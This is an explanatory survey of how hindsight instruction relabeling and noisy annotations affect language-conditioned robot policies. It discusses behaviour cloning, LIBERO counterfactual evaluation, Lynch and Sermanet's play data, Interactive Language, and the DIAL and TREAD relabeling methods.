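# Hindsight instruction relabeling and annotation noise in language-conditioned robot training

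## How a robot learns to act on instructions

Language-conditioned robot learning trains robots to carry out commands given in ordinary sentences, such as "open the drawer" or "put the bowl on the stove". Most of these robots learn from examples. A person steers a robot arm through a task by remote control, a computer logs the camera images and the arm's movements, and somebody attaches a sentence to the log. After training on thousands of logs, the robot should respond to a command by moving roughly as the arm did in logs with similar sentences.

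The sentence paired with a movement is sometimes the command that the operator received before starting. In hindsight relabeling, an annotator instead watches the video afterwards and writes a command that matches what the arm did. Some sentences do not fit the movement they accompany, whoever wrote them, and these are called annotation noise.

### Copying recorded behaviour

A trajectory is one recorded stretch of robot observations and actions, written $\tau = (o_0, a_0), (o_1, a_1), \ldots$ An observation $o_t$ holds the camera images at step $t$, often with readings from the robot's joints and gripper, and an action $a_t$ is a small movement command. The steps are short; in *Interactive Language* (Lynch, Wahid and colleagues, 2022), a robot pushed coloured blocks around a board, taking five steps a second. The average labelled clip lasts 5.8 seconds, so about thirty pairs of observation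 and action share one sentence as their label.

A policy is the learned function that maps what the robot sees, plus an instruction, to its next actions. The usual notation is $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, l)$, the probability that the policy assigns to action $a$ given observation $o$ and instruction $l$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the neural network.

The commonest way to set those numbers is behaviour cloning, which is supervised training of the policy to reproduce the recorded actions. For a dataset $D$ of trajectories with their instructions, the objective that Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, build on takes this form:

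$$\max_\theta \sum_{(\tau,\, l) \in D} \; \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, l)$$

At each step of each recording, the policy assigns a probability to the action the operator took, given the image at that moment and the attached sentence. Training adjusts the network to maximise the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. A recorded action with probability 0.9 contributes about −0.1, one with probability 0.5 contributes −0.7, and one with probability 0.01 contributes −4.6, so the largest penalties come from recorded actions to which the policy assigns almost no probability. For continuous movements, a probability density replaces the probability. Many teams use a variant of this method. For example, Lynch, Wahid and their co-workers minimised the squared distance between predicted and recorded actions, which is equivalent if the policy's predictions form a bell curve of fixed width.

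The instruction $l$ appears in this formula only as an input. No term measures whether $l$ correctly describes $\tau$, so wrong instructions get the same weight as right ones. Using $l$ improves the score only to the extent that it helps predict the action better than the picture alone does.

### Policies built on vision-language models

The leading policies today are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on a pretrained model of images and text. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) describes two influential VLAs, RT-2 and OpenVLA, as vision-language models further trained on internet-scale data and robot trajectories. This approach is attractive because a network that already connects the word "mug" with pictures of mugs should not need to relearn that connection from scarce and expensive robot data.

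*MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent open example of this construction. The researchers start with a model that answers questions about images and video, and train it further on about 3.3 million examples of spatial reasoning and pointing. They then connect it to a second network, the "action expert", which produces continuous arm movements. They train the action expert by flow matching, a method for turning random noise into a plausible action step by step. The calculation differs from the formula above, but the target is still the recorded action.

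Pretraining gives the policy some familiarity with language, but it does not guarantee that instructions will control the arm. The imbalance between language and images starts at the input, where an instruction typically takes up a few dozen tokens (the units the network processes) and the images take up hundreds or thousands.

### Two sentences for one recording

Suppose that the operator of a household robot receives the command "fetch the cup" and uses the robot to bring back a mug. The episode can go into the dataset with either of two instructions. "Fetch the cup" is the prior instruction, the command given before the behaviour was recorded. "Fetch the mug" is a hindsight instruction, written afterwards and chosen so that the behaviour fulfils it. The images and movements are the same in both cases, so only $l$ differs in the training objective. The policy learns to reach for a mug in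 response to "cup" if the episode is labelled with the prior instruction, and in response to "mug" if it is labelled with the hindsight instruction.

Whether the first filing is a mistake depends on what else was on the counter. If the mug was the only vessel there, few people would object to calling it a cup. If a teacup stood beside it, the instruction does not describe what the robot did. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) calls this pairing of a coherent trajectory with the wrong instruction an instruction-trajectory mismatch. The paper's examples are starker, such as a recording of a robot closing an oven under the label "open the oven". The robot moves competently in such an episode, so a filter that looks for failed or jerky movements will let it through.

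Hindsight relabeling removes this error and keeps an accurate record of what happened, but it discards the original instruction.

Real datasets contain both kinds of sentence, sometimes for the same recordings. In *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022) had operators carry out 80,000 demonstrations in office kitchens using a fixed list of 551 commands, then had annotators write new instructions for 2,800 of them. Lynch, Wahid and their co-workers relied more on hindsight. They prompted operators with goals such as making a square out of the blocks, but let them ignore the prompt and discarded it after the recording. The cup-and-mug situation can also arise without a human operator. In an example from *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, by Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a robot told to put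 a green container in a bowl put a roll of tape there instead, and a vision-language model supplied a sentence that matched what the robot had done.

### Following the words, or taking a hint

Suppose a cup and a mug sit side by side on a counter, and the command changes from "fetch the mug" to "fetch the cup" while the objects and the robot's arm stay where they are. A policy that follows the instruction will now send the arm to the cup. For another policy, the instruction may only shift the odds among behaviours that the scene already makes likely, so the arm can still go to the mug if the scene favours it strongly enough.

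Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, treat the policy's choice as a case of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For any two actions $a$ and $b$, the rule gives the odds between them once the instruction is known:

$$\frac{P(a \mid o, l)}{P(b \mid o, l)} = \frac{P(a \mid o)}{P(b \mid o)} \times \frac{P(l \mid o, a)}{P(l \mid o, b)}$$

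The first ratio on the right, the habit, is how much more likely one action is than the other in this scene before any instruction is given. The second, the pull of the instruction, is how much better the sentence fits one action than the other. Trained networks may not compute these ratios internally, but we can use the equation as a description of their output to do a small calculation.

Suppose that in the training recordings from this counter, operators went for the mug 19 times out of 20 and the cup once. Two hypothetical policies have both learned this habit, but naming an object multiplies its odds by 5 in the first policy and by 100 in the second. Given the command "fetch the cup", the first policy's odds are 19 to 5 in favour of the mug, so it fetches the cup only 21% of the time. The second policy's odds are 100 to 19 in favour of the cup, so it fetches the cup 84% of the time.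 The instruction influences both policies, but only the second usually follows it.

When given the usual command for this counter, "fetch the mug", the first policy succeeds 99% of the time and the second more than 99.9%. An evaluator who tests only this familiar scene and instruction would need thousands of trials to tell them apart. The weaker policy also does fairly well on a counter where training favoured neither object. It has no habit to overcome there, so a factor of 5 is enough for it to fetch the right object 83% of the time. A policy can therefore follow instructions in one scene and appear to ignore them in another, even though the words influence it equally strongly in both.

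### What LIBERO scores can and cannot show

Much of the research on this problem uses LIBERO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 130 simulated manipulation tasks. For each task, software generates an instruction from a template, chooses a scene, and writes the goal as a logical condition. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the condition is that the drawer is open and the bowl is inside. Human experts then recorded 50 demonstrations of each task by remote control. LIBERO's instructions are therefore clean prior instructions, written before the demonstrations were recorded. A policy succeeds if the condition holds at the end, whatever led the policy to bring it about.

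Experiments with VLAs mostly use four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each, which differ in how much a policy needs the instruction to identify the task. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks start with the same objects in the same places, so a policy can't identify the task from the starting image. LIBERO-Object asks for a different item in each task, but Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that each target comes with its own arrangement of other items, so a policy can identify the target from the arrangement. Every LIBERO-Spatial task is to put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and the instruction distinguishes the bowls only by location. But each task also has its own starting layout, so a policy can learn which bowl to take from the layout alone. LIBERO-10, also known as LIBERO-Long, contains longer tasks with several steps, and a policy can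 usually identify these from the scene too.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (*LangForce*, 2026) measured how much this matters by training one VLA on all four suites in the normal way and another of the same design with the instruction hidden throughout.

| Suite | How its tasks differ | Success with instructions | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | Same scene, different goals | 97.4% | 9.8% |
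| LIBERO-Spatial | Same goal, different starting layouts | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | Different target, each with its own surroundings | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-10 | Different multi-step tasks, mostly in different scenes | 92.0% | 86.0% |

The policy in the last column received no instructions, so it cannot follow them. It still averages 92% on Spatial, Object and 10, against 96% for its counterpart with instructions. A policy can therefore average above 90% on those suites while ignoring language completely. The score without instructions collapses only on Goal, where it falls to about what choosing among ten tasks at random would yield.

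The remedy is a counterfactual test, which pairs a familiar scene with a different instruction from the one it had in training. Each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes contains six objects, and *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) names each object in turn while keeping the layout and the robot's position fixed. This gives 60 combinations of scene and target, of which ordinary evaluation covers ten. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, one VLA completed the swapped instruction on 97% of Goal episodes but at most 1% of Object episodes. A failure does not always mean that the robot ignored the instruction, because it may reach for the right object and then drop it. Fang, Feng and their co-workers therefore count contact with the named object separately from completion of the task.

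High scores on Goal show that the policy uses the instruction, but they show less about how. When each of ten tasks always comes with the same sentence, the sentences can work as arbitrary labels, and *How to Instruct Your Robot* observes that in most policies language serves mainly as a task identifier. Liu and his co-workers found early evidence for this when their policies did no better with pretrained encodings of the task descriptions than with encodings of task IDs. Those policies were small networks that predate current VLAs, so the finding may not carry over. But it does mean that a policy could follow the words in the sense defined here, switching correctly from one trained sentence to another, and still respond poorly to a sentence it was not trained on.

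### From labels to meaning

Label quality and the variety of tasks within each scene both affect how closely a policy follows its instructions. The training objective gives some reason to expect accurate hindsight instructions to produce policies that follow the words, and loose or mistaken ones to produce policies that treat the words as hints, because a sentence that reliably matches the movement is a better predictor of it. But LIBERO's labels are already accurate, and on three of its suites the words add almost nothing to what the policy can predict from the scene. The effect of each labelling practice therefore has to be tested by experiment, and an experiment that changes only label quality or only task variety may find no effect because of the other.

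It is also unclear whether either behaviour amounts to understanding what the user meant. The operator who brought a mug on the command "fetch the cup" may have misheard, or may have understood that the person wanted coffee and that the teacup was too small. The recording looks the same in both cases. Keeping the prior instruction therefore preserves any such understanding along with the mistakes, while replacing it with a hindsight instruction erases both. A policy that later brings a mug to someone who asked for a cup might have learned how people use the word, or only that people usually fetch the mug from this counter.

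## Instructions written by people after the behaviour

Hindsight instructions let researchers train robots on behaviour recorded without a command. A team that records demonstrations task by task has to define each task in advance, reset the scene after every attempt and filter out the failures. Lynch and Sermanet avoided this work by recording operators who had no assigned task and adding the instructions later.

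### Adding sentences to unscripted play

The robot was a simulated arm at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a loose block and three buttons. Operators moved the arm by remote control and tried out whatever the objects allowed, which roboticists call "play". The recordings totalled about seven hours and had no tasks marked in them.

Lynch and Sermanet cut the recording into windows of one to two seconds. They used every possible starting frame and a range of lengths, so the windows overlap heavily, and seven hours of play produce about 10 million of them. The last frame of each window is used as its goal. Because the arm reached that state, the movements before it count as a correct demonstration of how to get there. Reinforcement-learning researchers were already relabelling goals in this way.

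A user can't easily supply a picture of the result they want, so Lynch and Sermanet also drew 10,000 windows of recorded behaviour at random and had untrained annotators write an instruction for each. The annotator watched the clip on a loop, with its first and last frames alongside, and typed the instruction that would take the robot from one to the other. The guidelines called for only the main actions, in words that would lead another person to produce a similar video.
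They preferred a purpose, such as "open the drawer", to directions for where to put the fingers. The requirement is stricter in the researchers' pseudocode, where the annotator supplies an instruction that makes the recorded trajectory optimal.

### One policy for pictures and sentences

Only one window in a thousand had a sentence, so Lynch and Sermanet trained a single policy on both kinds of goal, a method they call multicontext imitation learning. One network, $f_{\text{img}}$, turns a goal picture $g$ into a list of 32 numbers. Another, $f_{\text{text}}$, turns a sentence $l$ into a list of the same length. The policy receives this list and the current observation, whichever network the list came from. Training maximises the average of two behaviour-cloning scores:

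$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,\, g)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid o_t, f_{\text{img}}(g)\big)\Big] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,\, l)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid o_t, f_{\text{text}}(l)\big)\Big]$$

The left-hand term averages over all the windows, and the right-hand term averages over the 10,000 that have sentences. The policy can learn most of its arm control from the plentiful picture goals, so the sentences are needed mainly to teach the text network which list of numbers stands for which outcome.

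Lynch and Sermanet tested the policies on 18 kinds of task, singly and in chains of four.

| Training data | Goal at test time | Single task | Four in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours of scripted demonstrations, with sentences | Sentence | 20.0% | 7.1% |
| 1.5 hours of play, with sentences for some windows | Sentence | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| 7 hours of play, with sentences for some windows | Sentence | 68.6% | 52.1% |
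| 7 hours of play, no sentences | Picture | 66.4% | 53.0% |

Goals given as sentences worked about as well as goals given as pictures, which is impressive given how few sentences there were. The gap between scripted demonstrations and play reflects the variety of the play data and the extra training on picture goals. It is not evidence that hindsight instructions beat instructions written beforehand, because annotators labelled the scripted demonstrations in hindsight too.

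The test language also suited the method, because annotators produced the test instructions the same way as the training ones, by watching videos of completed tasks, and 74.3% of the test instructions also appeared in the training data. The policy was therefore responding to the words of people describing a robot, and nobody had checked whether people who wanted something done would use the same words. Lynch and Sermanet did try about 15,000 unfamiliar synonyms, though only for the same tasks. The policy succeeded on 37.6% of them, or 60.2% when its text network started from an encoder pretrained on multilingual text.

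### Letting annotators choose the event

A random window may contain nothing worth describing. Lynch and Sermanet's labels include "do nothing" and "slightly close your hand", as well as sentences that join three unrelated movements because the window spanned them. The researcher also has to fix the window length in advance, and results are sensitive to that choice.

In *Interactive Language*, Lynch and colleagues let the annotators choose the window. Ten operators used four real robots to record 2,700 hours of block-pushing in episodes of about ten minutes. Sixty-four crowd workers then watched the videos. The researchers asked them to find 24 coherent behaviours in each video, half short and half somewhat longer, mark where each began and ended, and describe it as a command.

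To see whether this helped, the team compared labels for random windows, labels for chosen events, and commands from real tests of the robot.

| Share of sentences | Random windows | Chosen events | Real test commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involve contact with an object | 86% | 91% | 89% |
| Directed at a particular object or location | 47% | 83% | 84% |
| Compound, with several actions in one sentence | 16% | under 1% | under 1% |

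Labels for chosen events resemble real commands much more closely. This matters for instruction following because a sentence that names an object or a place can distinguish one behaviour from another in the same scene, while "move your hand to the right" fits the start of many behaviours. However, the comparison is based on counts of sentence features in a subset of the data, not on policies trained on the two kinds of label, so any benefit to the robot's behaviour is an inference.

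Human labelling became the bottleneck. Even with sixteen annotators for every robot, the team had labelled only 488 hours, or 18% of the recorded hours, when training began. Those 488 hours contained 299,000 demonstrations with about 87,000 different instructions. The public dataset, Language-Table, adds simulated and later recordings and holds nearly 600,000 demonstrations.

That 18% is not directly comparable with the under 1% that the earlier project reported labelling, because Lynch and Sermanet counted overlapping windows. Their 10,000 clips of one to two seconds add up to between three and six hours of video, taken from a seven-hour recording. Even allowing for overlap between random draws, the annotators would have seen roughly a third to a half of everything the operators did. Annotation was still cheap, since it took only 10,000 short sentences, but the result does not show that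 a robot can learn language from a recording that is 99% undescribed.

### How the team arrived at 93.5%

The best-known result of *Interactive Language* is an estimated 93.5% success rate over 87,000 commands. The team drew 20 of these crowd-written commands at random and ran each one ten times on a real robot. They reported a 95% confidence interval of 90.1% to 96.9%, which matches the standard formula for 200 independent trials. Because each command was repeated ten times, the uncertainty is larger if some commands are reliably harder than others. Among the six commands that the paper lists individually, success rates ranged from 80% to 100%.

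The 20 sentences came from the same pool as the training labels, so the estimate covers commands that the policy had almost certainly seen before and is little guide to how it handles new ones. It is still good evidence that the policy follows the words. The same eight blocks are on the board in every episode, so a policy that ignored the instruction could not tell whether the user wants the blue triangle in the top left corner or the red star separated from the red circle.

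A further experiment shows how much the robot's success depended on the person giving the commands. The team set 20 larger goals, such as arranging the blocks in a particular shape, and tried each three times. When a person watched the robot and issued commands as it worked, 85% of attempts succeeded, with an average of 15 instructions per attempt. When the person had to write all the commands beforehand, the success rate fell to 25%. The policy carried out short, literal commands, and the person kept track of the larger goal and corrected the robot when it went off course.

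### What newer systems kept

Several large projects from 2025 and 2026 still add language to behaviour after recording it, but people now write less of it. Xiaomi's robotics group trained *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) on more than 100,000 hours of manipulation, mostly recorded by people using handheld grippers. Marking events by hand was too slow at that scale, so the group went back to cutting the recordings into segments of equal length. A vision-language model then described how the grippers and objects changed in each segment. Processing the whole collection took about two weeks.

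Lynch and Sermanet trained on goal images so that they could use the windows that had no sentence. Xiaomi's group had a sentence for every segment, so they conditioned the policy on language alone.

Xiaomi's group still used event selection in a later training stage. That stage uses about 10,000 hours of data, including clips that people had cut to fit particular actions, and replaces the descriptions of change with imperative instructions. The stated purpose is to match how people prompt robots, which was also the reason for event selection in *Interactive Language*. The match is looser here because some of the published examples join two complete tasks with a semicolon. Pretraining on 20,000 hours raised success in unfamiliar rooms from 26% to 75%, but those experiments varied the amount of data and the size of the model, so they do not isolate the effect of either style of label.

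In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026), scripts and a vision-language model generate the detailed descriptions of robot trajectories. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) extends after-the-fact labelling to videos of people working with their own hands. The researchers label these videos with text describing what each arm is doing, as they do for their robot recordings.

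*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) keeps human hindsight labels but treats them as incomplete. Its agent acts in video games and other virtual worlds, so the evidence comes from outside robotics. Some of the data comes from people who play freely and later describe their own actions, descriptions the team says are "not causally tied to the player's intent". In another method, called Setter-Solver, one person watches the game and gives live instructions while a second person carries them out, so the instruction always comes before the action. SIMA 2 succeeds about twice as often as its predecessor, but it also uses a much stronger language model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the live instructions.

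### Why accurate descriptions favour following the words

When the annotator is right, a hindsight instruction is true of the behaviour beside it, which a prior instruction need not be.

The household counter from the previous section shows how much this can matter. Suppose people ask for the cup and the mug equally often, and operators bring the wrong one 10% of the time. With the original commands as labels, "fetch the cup" is nine times as likely to accompany a recording of the cup as a recording of the mug, so the pull of the instruction in the earlier equation is 9. If an annotator relabels the videos and mislabels only 1% of them, the pull rises to 99. A policy that fits the relabelled data well will follow the instruction even against a much stronger habit.

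The calculation assumes that both vessels appear in the same scene and that the annotator's sentence distinguishes them. The playroom and the block table meet the first condition because every object is always present by design.

The second condition can fail even when every label is true. Mees, Hermann and Burgard (2022), in *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, applied Lynch and Sermanet's method to CALVIN, a simulated benchmark whose tasks include handling coloured blocks. Instructions about the blocks often differ only in colour, and they argue that most pretrained language models have difficulty representing that difference usefully. They added a training objective that rewards the network for matching each video to its own sentence and penalises matches with other sentences in the same batch. This objective trains the distinction directly,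 whereas behaviour cloning trains it only through the colour word's small effect on the predicted movements.

### What the rewritten instruction leaves out

The operators' prompts in *Interactive Language*, such as "surround the yellow heart with the others", were the closest thing they had to a user's request, but the team discarded them. The team trained on recordings even when the operator had worked towards the wrong prompt or knocked blocks off the table.

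Writing instructions after the behaviour is sensible for literal commands. An operator who builds a line instead of a circle may still push the red star below the yellow heart along the way, and that clip is a sound demonstration of "push the red star below the yellow heart". Accidents are riskier. If the blue cube slides off the board, "push the blue cube off the board" is an accurate label, but "push the blue cube to the edge" trains the policy to overshoot. The policy was trained on such accidents only when annotators chose to describe them.

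Rewriting also removes any trace of an aim that the behaviour does not reveal. Call the aim of the person who gave the original command $g$. The annotator sees the trajectory $\tau$ and nothing else, so the hindsight instruction $l_h$ satisfies

$$P(l_h \mid \tau, g) = P(l_h \mid \tau)$$

A label written from a video cannot include any part of the aim that the video doesn't show. A policy trained only on pairs of behaviour and label learns which behaviour would lead an onlooker to write a given sentence. This differs slightly from what a user needs, which is the behaviour that a person who says the sentence wants. The two behaviours match as long as people describe and request things in the same way.

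A description of behaviour can differ from the request that prompted it, as in the earlier case of the coffee drinker, where the operator served the speaker by departing from the literal words. Relabelling makes that episode an ordinary example of fetching a mug, and if every label in the dataset is an accurate hindsight instruction, no such departures remain. Indirect requests disappear for the same reason, since nobody who watches a robot close a window would caption the video "it's cold in here". The policy then has no training examples from which to learn when a speaker's aim differs from the literal words.

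This argument rests on how the data are constructed, and none of these projects tested it. A direct test would be to train two policies on the same trajectories, one with the original requests and one with hindsight instructions, and compare them on commands whose literal reading is not what the speaker wants. Xiao, Chan and their colleagues kept both kinds of sentence for 2,800 recordings, but their operators worked from a fixed list of commands, so the recordings probably contain few such cases.

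The missing cases may be common in ordinary speech. *Situated Instruction Following* (2024) criticises the usual research setup, in which an agent works alone in an empty house, for producing simplified and artificially "complete" language. Its tasks instead include a human speaker whose instructions are ambiguous and whose intentions change over time, and leading instruction-following systems handled them poorly. The paper did not trace these failures to hindsight labels, so the result is evidence about how much the gap matters, but not about what causes it.

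Annotators may recover some of the operator's purpose when they write instructions from video. Lynch and Sermanet asked them to imagine giving an instruction, and "open the drawer" includes a guess about what the movement was for. But the guess has to fit what happened. If an operator tries to put a block in the drawer and misses, "drop the block on the table" fits the video but omits what the operator was trying to do.

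A stronger reply is that the policy may not need to work out what users mean if something else does it first. In the block experiments, a person turned a larger aim into literal commands. In SIMA 2, the language model can do some of this. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, the agent infers that the user means the red house and goes there. With such an interpreter, it helps if the policy follows each command exactly, because the interpreter can then rely on the policy. The argument therefore applies mainly to systems that pass the user's own words straight to a policy trained on hindsight labels.

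Collecting the instruction first, as in Setter-Solver, would preserve the original request. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026), a paper on training data for self-driving cars, examines what that ordering buys. Let $A$ be a driver's recorded manoeuvre, $S$ the situation beforehand and $L'$ a label written afterwards. Then

$$P(A \mid \mathrm{do}(L' = \ell'), S) = P(A \mid S)$$

where "do" means that somebody sets the label by hand. Changing the caption of a finished drive cannot change the drive, even though the caption may predict the manoeuvre perfectly to anyone who reads it. The equation describes how the data came about. It does not imply that a policy trained on them will ignore instructions, and the paper accepts that hindsight labels can supply useful goals. It leaves open whether such a policy follows a new instruction that conflicts with the other cues.

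An instruction given before an action can influence it, but the order alone does not prove that it did. A navigator who says "turn left" and a driver who turns left may both be reacting to the same traffic jam, and the driver might have turned without being told.

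## Instructions written by models after the behaviour

Xiao and colleagues faced the same shortage of human labels that limited *Interactive Language*. They had human descriptions for only 2,800 of their 80,000 kitchen demonstrations. Their method, DIAL (Data-driven Instruction Augmentation for Language-conditioned Control), uses those descriptions to train a model that labels the rest.

Every recording already had the command given to the operator, but these commands omitted many details of what the operator did. An operator told to "pick coke can" might take the leftmost of three cans. That recording also demonstrates "pick the left can".

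### Matching sentences to recordings

Annotators saw the first and last frames of a recording and wrote the instruction they would give a robot to get from one to the other. Each recording received two independently written instructions, which made 5,600 pairs of recording and instruction.

Xiao and colleagues used the pairs to fine-tune CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on internet images and captions to judge which caption belongs to which image. The image network converts the two frames into numbers, and a small added network merges them into one vector $e$. The text network converts each candidate sentence $l_i$ into a vector $z_i$. All the vectors have length one, so the product $z_i \cdot e$ is larger when the sentence and the recording point in more similar directions. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities:

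$$P(l_i \mid \text{first frame, last frame}) = \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot e / \alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j \cdot e / \alpha)}$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how sharply the probability concentrates on the best matches. During fine-tuning, the sum runs over the 64 sentences in a training batch, and training raises the probability of the sentence that the annotator wrote for that recording. A second term trains the network to pick out the right recording for each sentence. Labels were much less accurate when the team used CLIP without fine-tuning, or skipped the internet training and trained the same network on robot data from random starting weights.

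DIAL labels a recording by ranking 18,719 existing sentences, about half from the annotators and half from GPT-3, an early large language model. The team wrote the GPT-3 prompt to encourage invented details, so "pick up the orange" could become "retrieve the orange from the sink". They expected CLIP to filter out details that did not fit the recording.

They tried two rules for choosing among the ranked sentences. Top-$k$ selection attaches the $k$ best sentences to every recording. Minimum-probability selection attaches only sentences whose probability is at least $p$, so a recording can have at most $1/p$ labels and may have none. In one example, the operator's command was "place green can in white bowl". A threshold of 0.2 keeps only the top sentence, which correctly adds that the bowl is on the left side of the table. Taking the top three also includes a false statement that the can is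 close to the water bottle.

Besides removing errors, the threshold can discard an accurate description because the pool holds too many others like it. The probabilities for a recording add up to one, so ten equally good paraphrases would get 0.1 each and all miss a threshold of 0.2. The rule therefore favours recordings for which one sentence stands out.

### How many wrong labels the policy tolerated

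Human raters judged the accuracy of the top 20 sentences for each of 50 recordings. The best-ranked sentence was correct 68% of the time and the twentieth 20%. The team then trained a policy on each set of generated labels, together with the operators' commands and the annotators' descriptions, and tested it on 60 instructions that were not in the training data. Each policy had about 80 trials on a real robot.

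| Selection rule | Generated labels | Accuracy | Wrong labels as a share of all training labels | Success on novel instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generated labels | 0 | – | 0% | 42.5% |
| $p = 0.3$ | 17,013 | 76.0% | 4% | 56.3% |
| $p = 0.2$ | 38,516 | 68.8% | 10% | 60.0% |
| Top 1 | 80,000 | 68.0% | 15% | 50.0% |
| $p = 0.1$ | 128,422 | 61.9% | 23% | 40.0% |
| Top 3 | 240,000 | 65.3% | 26% | 48.8% |
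| Top 10 | 800,000 | 57.0% | 39% | 35.0% |

The fourth column is a calculation from the others. It treats every command and human description as correct.

The best policy beat the policy without generated labels by 17.5 points, even though nearly a third of its 38,516 generated labels were wrong. Those wrong labels made up only about a tenth of the training set, which also included 85,600 other labels. Errors outweighed the benefit of adding more labels well before the largest set. That set of 800,000 labels produced the weakest policy, although about 456,000 of them were accurate, 17 times as many as in the set of 38,516. With 80 trials each, the gap between the best policy (60.0%) and the weakest (35.0%) is too large to put down to chance, while the gap between 60.0% and 56.3% is too small to be meaningful.

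It is harder to say how much of the decline the errors caused, because the number, diversity and accuracy of the labels vary together. A higher $k$ attaches more sentences to each recording and brings in different vocabulary. It also raises the share of generated labels in the training set, from about 31% in the best case to 90% in the worst. The top-1 set and the $p = 0.2$ set have practically the same accuracy, yet their policies scored 50.0% and 60.0%. That difference could be due to chance or to the threshold tending to select sentences that stand out. A controlled test would fix the recordings and the number of labels, and vary only how many are wrong.

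The errors were probably also mild. CLIP ranks sentences higher when they resemble a correct description, so a wrong label often has most of its content right. The sentence with the misplaced water bottle still names the correct can, the correct action and the bowl, and a policy can learn a good deal from such a label. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a recording of a closing drawer is labelled "open the drawer".

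### Operators' commands against later descriptions

Xiao and colleagues also trained policies on different combinations of the three kinds of label, using the $p = 0.2$ set for the generated labels.

| Labels in training | Success on novel instructions |
|---|---|
| 5,600 human descriptions | 27.5% |
| 80,000 operator commands | 33.8% |
| Commands and human descriptions | 42.5% |
| Commands and generated labels | 36.7% |
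| Human descriptions and generated labels | 47.5% |
| All three | 60.0% |

The first two rows compare hindsight instructions with prior instructions, but not on equal terms. The policy trained on human descriptions scored within about six points of the one trained on commands, using only 2,800 recordings, or one twenty-ninth of the robot data. However, crowd workers wrote some of the test instructions in the same free style as the descriptions, which favours the policy trained on them. Nobody trained a policy on the same 2,800 recordings with the commands alone, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

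The increase from 42.5% to 60.0% is easier to interpret because the recordings are the same and only the number of sentences attached to them grows. The human descriptions seem to matter more than would be expected from their number. Without them, the policy trained on commands and generated labels reached only 36.7%. The descriptions may matter this much because they were the only free-form sentences in the mixture that were reliably true.

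Most of the improvement came from spatial instructions such as "pick the left coke can", where success rose from 46% to 68%. On rewordings of the operators' commands, it rose only from 60% to 67%. We would expect this if the new labels included spatial distinctions that the commands lacked. The 46% is consistent with a policy that ignores "left", since in a scene with two cans it would still take the correct one about half the time.

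In one demonstration, the researchers kept the starting scene fixed and asked in turn for the right, middle and left cans. The DIAL policy went to the requested can each time, while the other policies repeated the same motion or seemed to pick a can at random. Because only the instruction changed, this is direct evidence that the DIAL policy follows the words. But the researchers present the test as an illustration and give no success rate for sets of instructions that share a scene. The 60.0% average covers many scenes and does not separate choosing the correct object from grasping it.

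### Rewording without looking at the scene

Paraphrasing the existing instructions without looking at the images is an easier way to get more variety. The team tried three versions, and all scored below the 42.5% that the policy reached with no additional labels. Replacing words with synonyms from a list gave 27.5%, replacing whole instructions with GPT-3's suggestions gave 30.0%, and adding random noise to the numbers that represent each sentence gave 33.8%.

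These methods did not help with spatial instructions because no synonym for "pick coke can" adds the information that the can was on the left. Success on the reworded commands fell from 60% to between 40% and 47%, even though this was the category in which paraphrasing should have helped.

The synonym list may be part of the explanation, because a paraphrase that is harmless in conversation can be false or ambiguous when paired with a particular image. The list allows "bowl" to become "half dome" or "chalice", and "bottle" to become "recycleable". It can turn "apple" into "small apple" whatever the apple's size. It can also turn both a bag of chips and a chocolate bar into a kind of "snack", which blurs a useful distinction.

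The GPT-3 suggestions may have been worse. The paper's appendix gives two accounts of how the team produced them, and either method could attach a false instruction to a recording. In one account, GPT-3 received the prompt that encourages invented details, and no image model removed them afterwards. In the other, it received a prompt meant to preserve the meaning, but the published version of that prompt asks for tasks that could be done with the objects on a table, and its examples include "peel the orange".

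The random noise leaves the words unchanged but can make sentences with similar vectors hard to tell apart. Its strength was 0.05 in each of 512 dimensions, which gives the noise vector a typical length of about 1.1. If the policy's sentence vectors have length one, as they do when CLIP is fine-tuned, the noise is typically larger than the sentence vectors.

With 80 trials per policy, the drop to 33.8% could be due to chance, and the drop to 27.5% is borderline. It is safer to conclude that blind rewording did not help, and that DIAL's labels helped because they were connected to the images.

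### Cutting videos into smaller tasks

Two still frames cannot show how the robot got from one to the other, and Xiao and colleagues named full videos as the natural next step. Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* with a method called TREAD. They applied it to 570 demonstrations from LIBERO using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, without fine-tuning it on robot data.

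The model first receives the original instruction and the opening frame, and writes a plan of the movements the task should require. The plan for "Place bowl in the top drawer" needs an extra step if the drawer is closed. The model then receives the video along with this plan, and marks when each movement starts and ends. Dividing the video without a plan had given poor results. Finally, the model rewords each step using the colours, shapes and positions of objects in the scene. "Pick up the blue coffee mug" might become "retrieve the coffee mug next to the laptop". Training mixes the short labelled segments with the original recordings.

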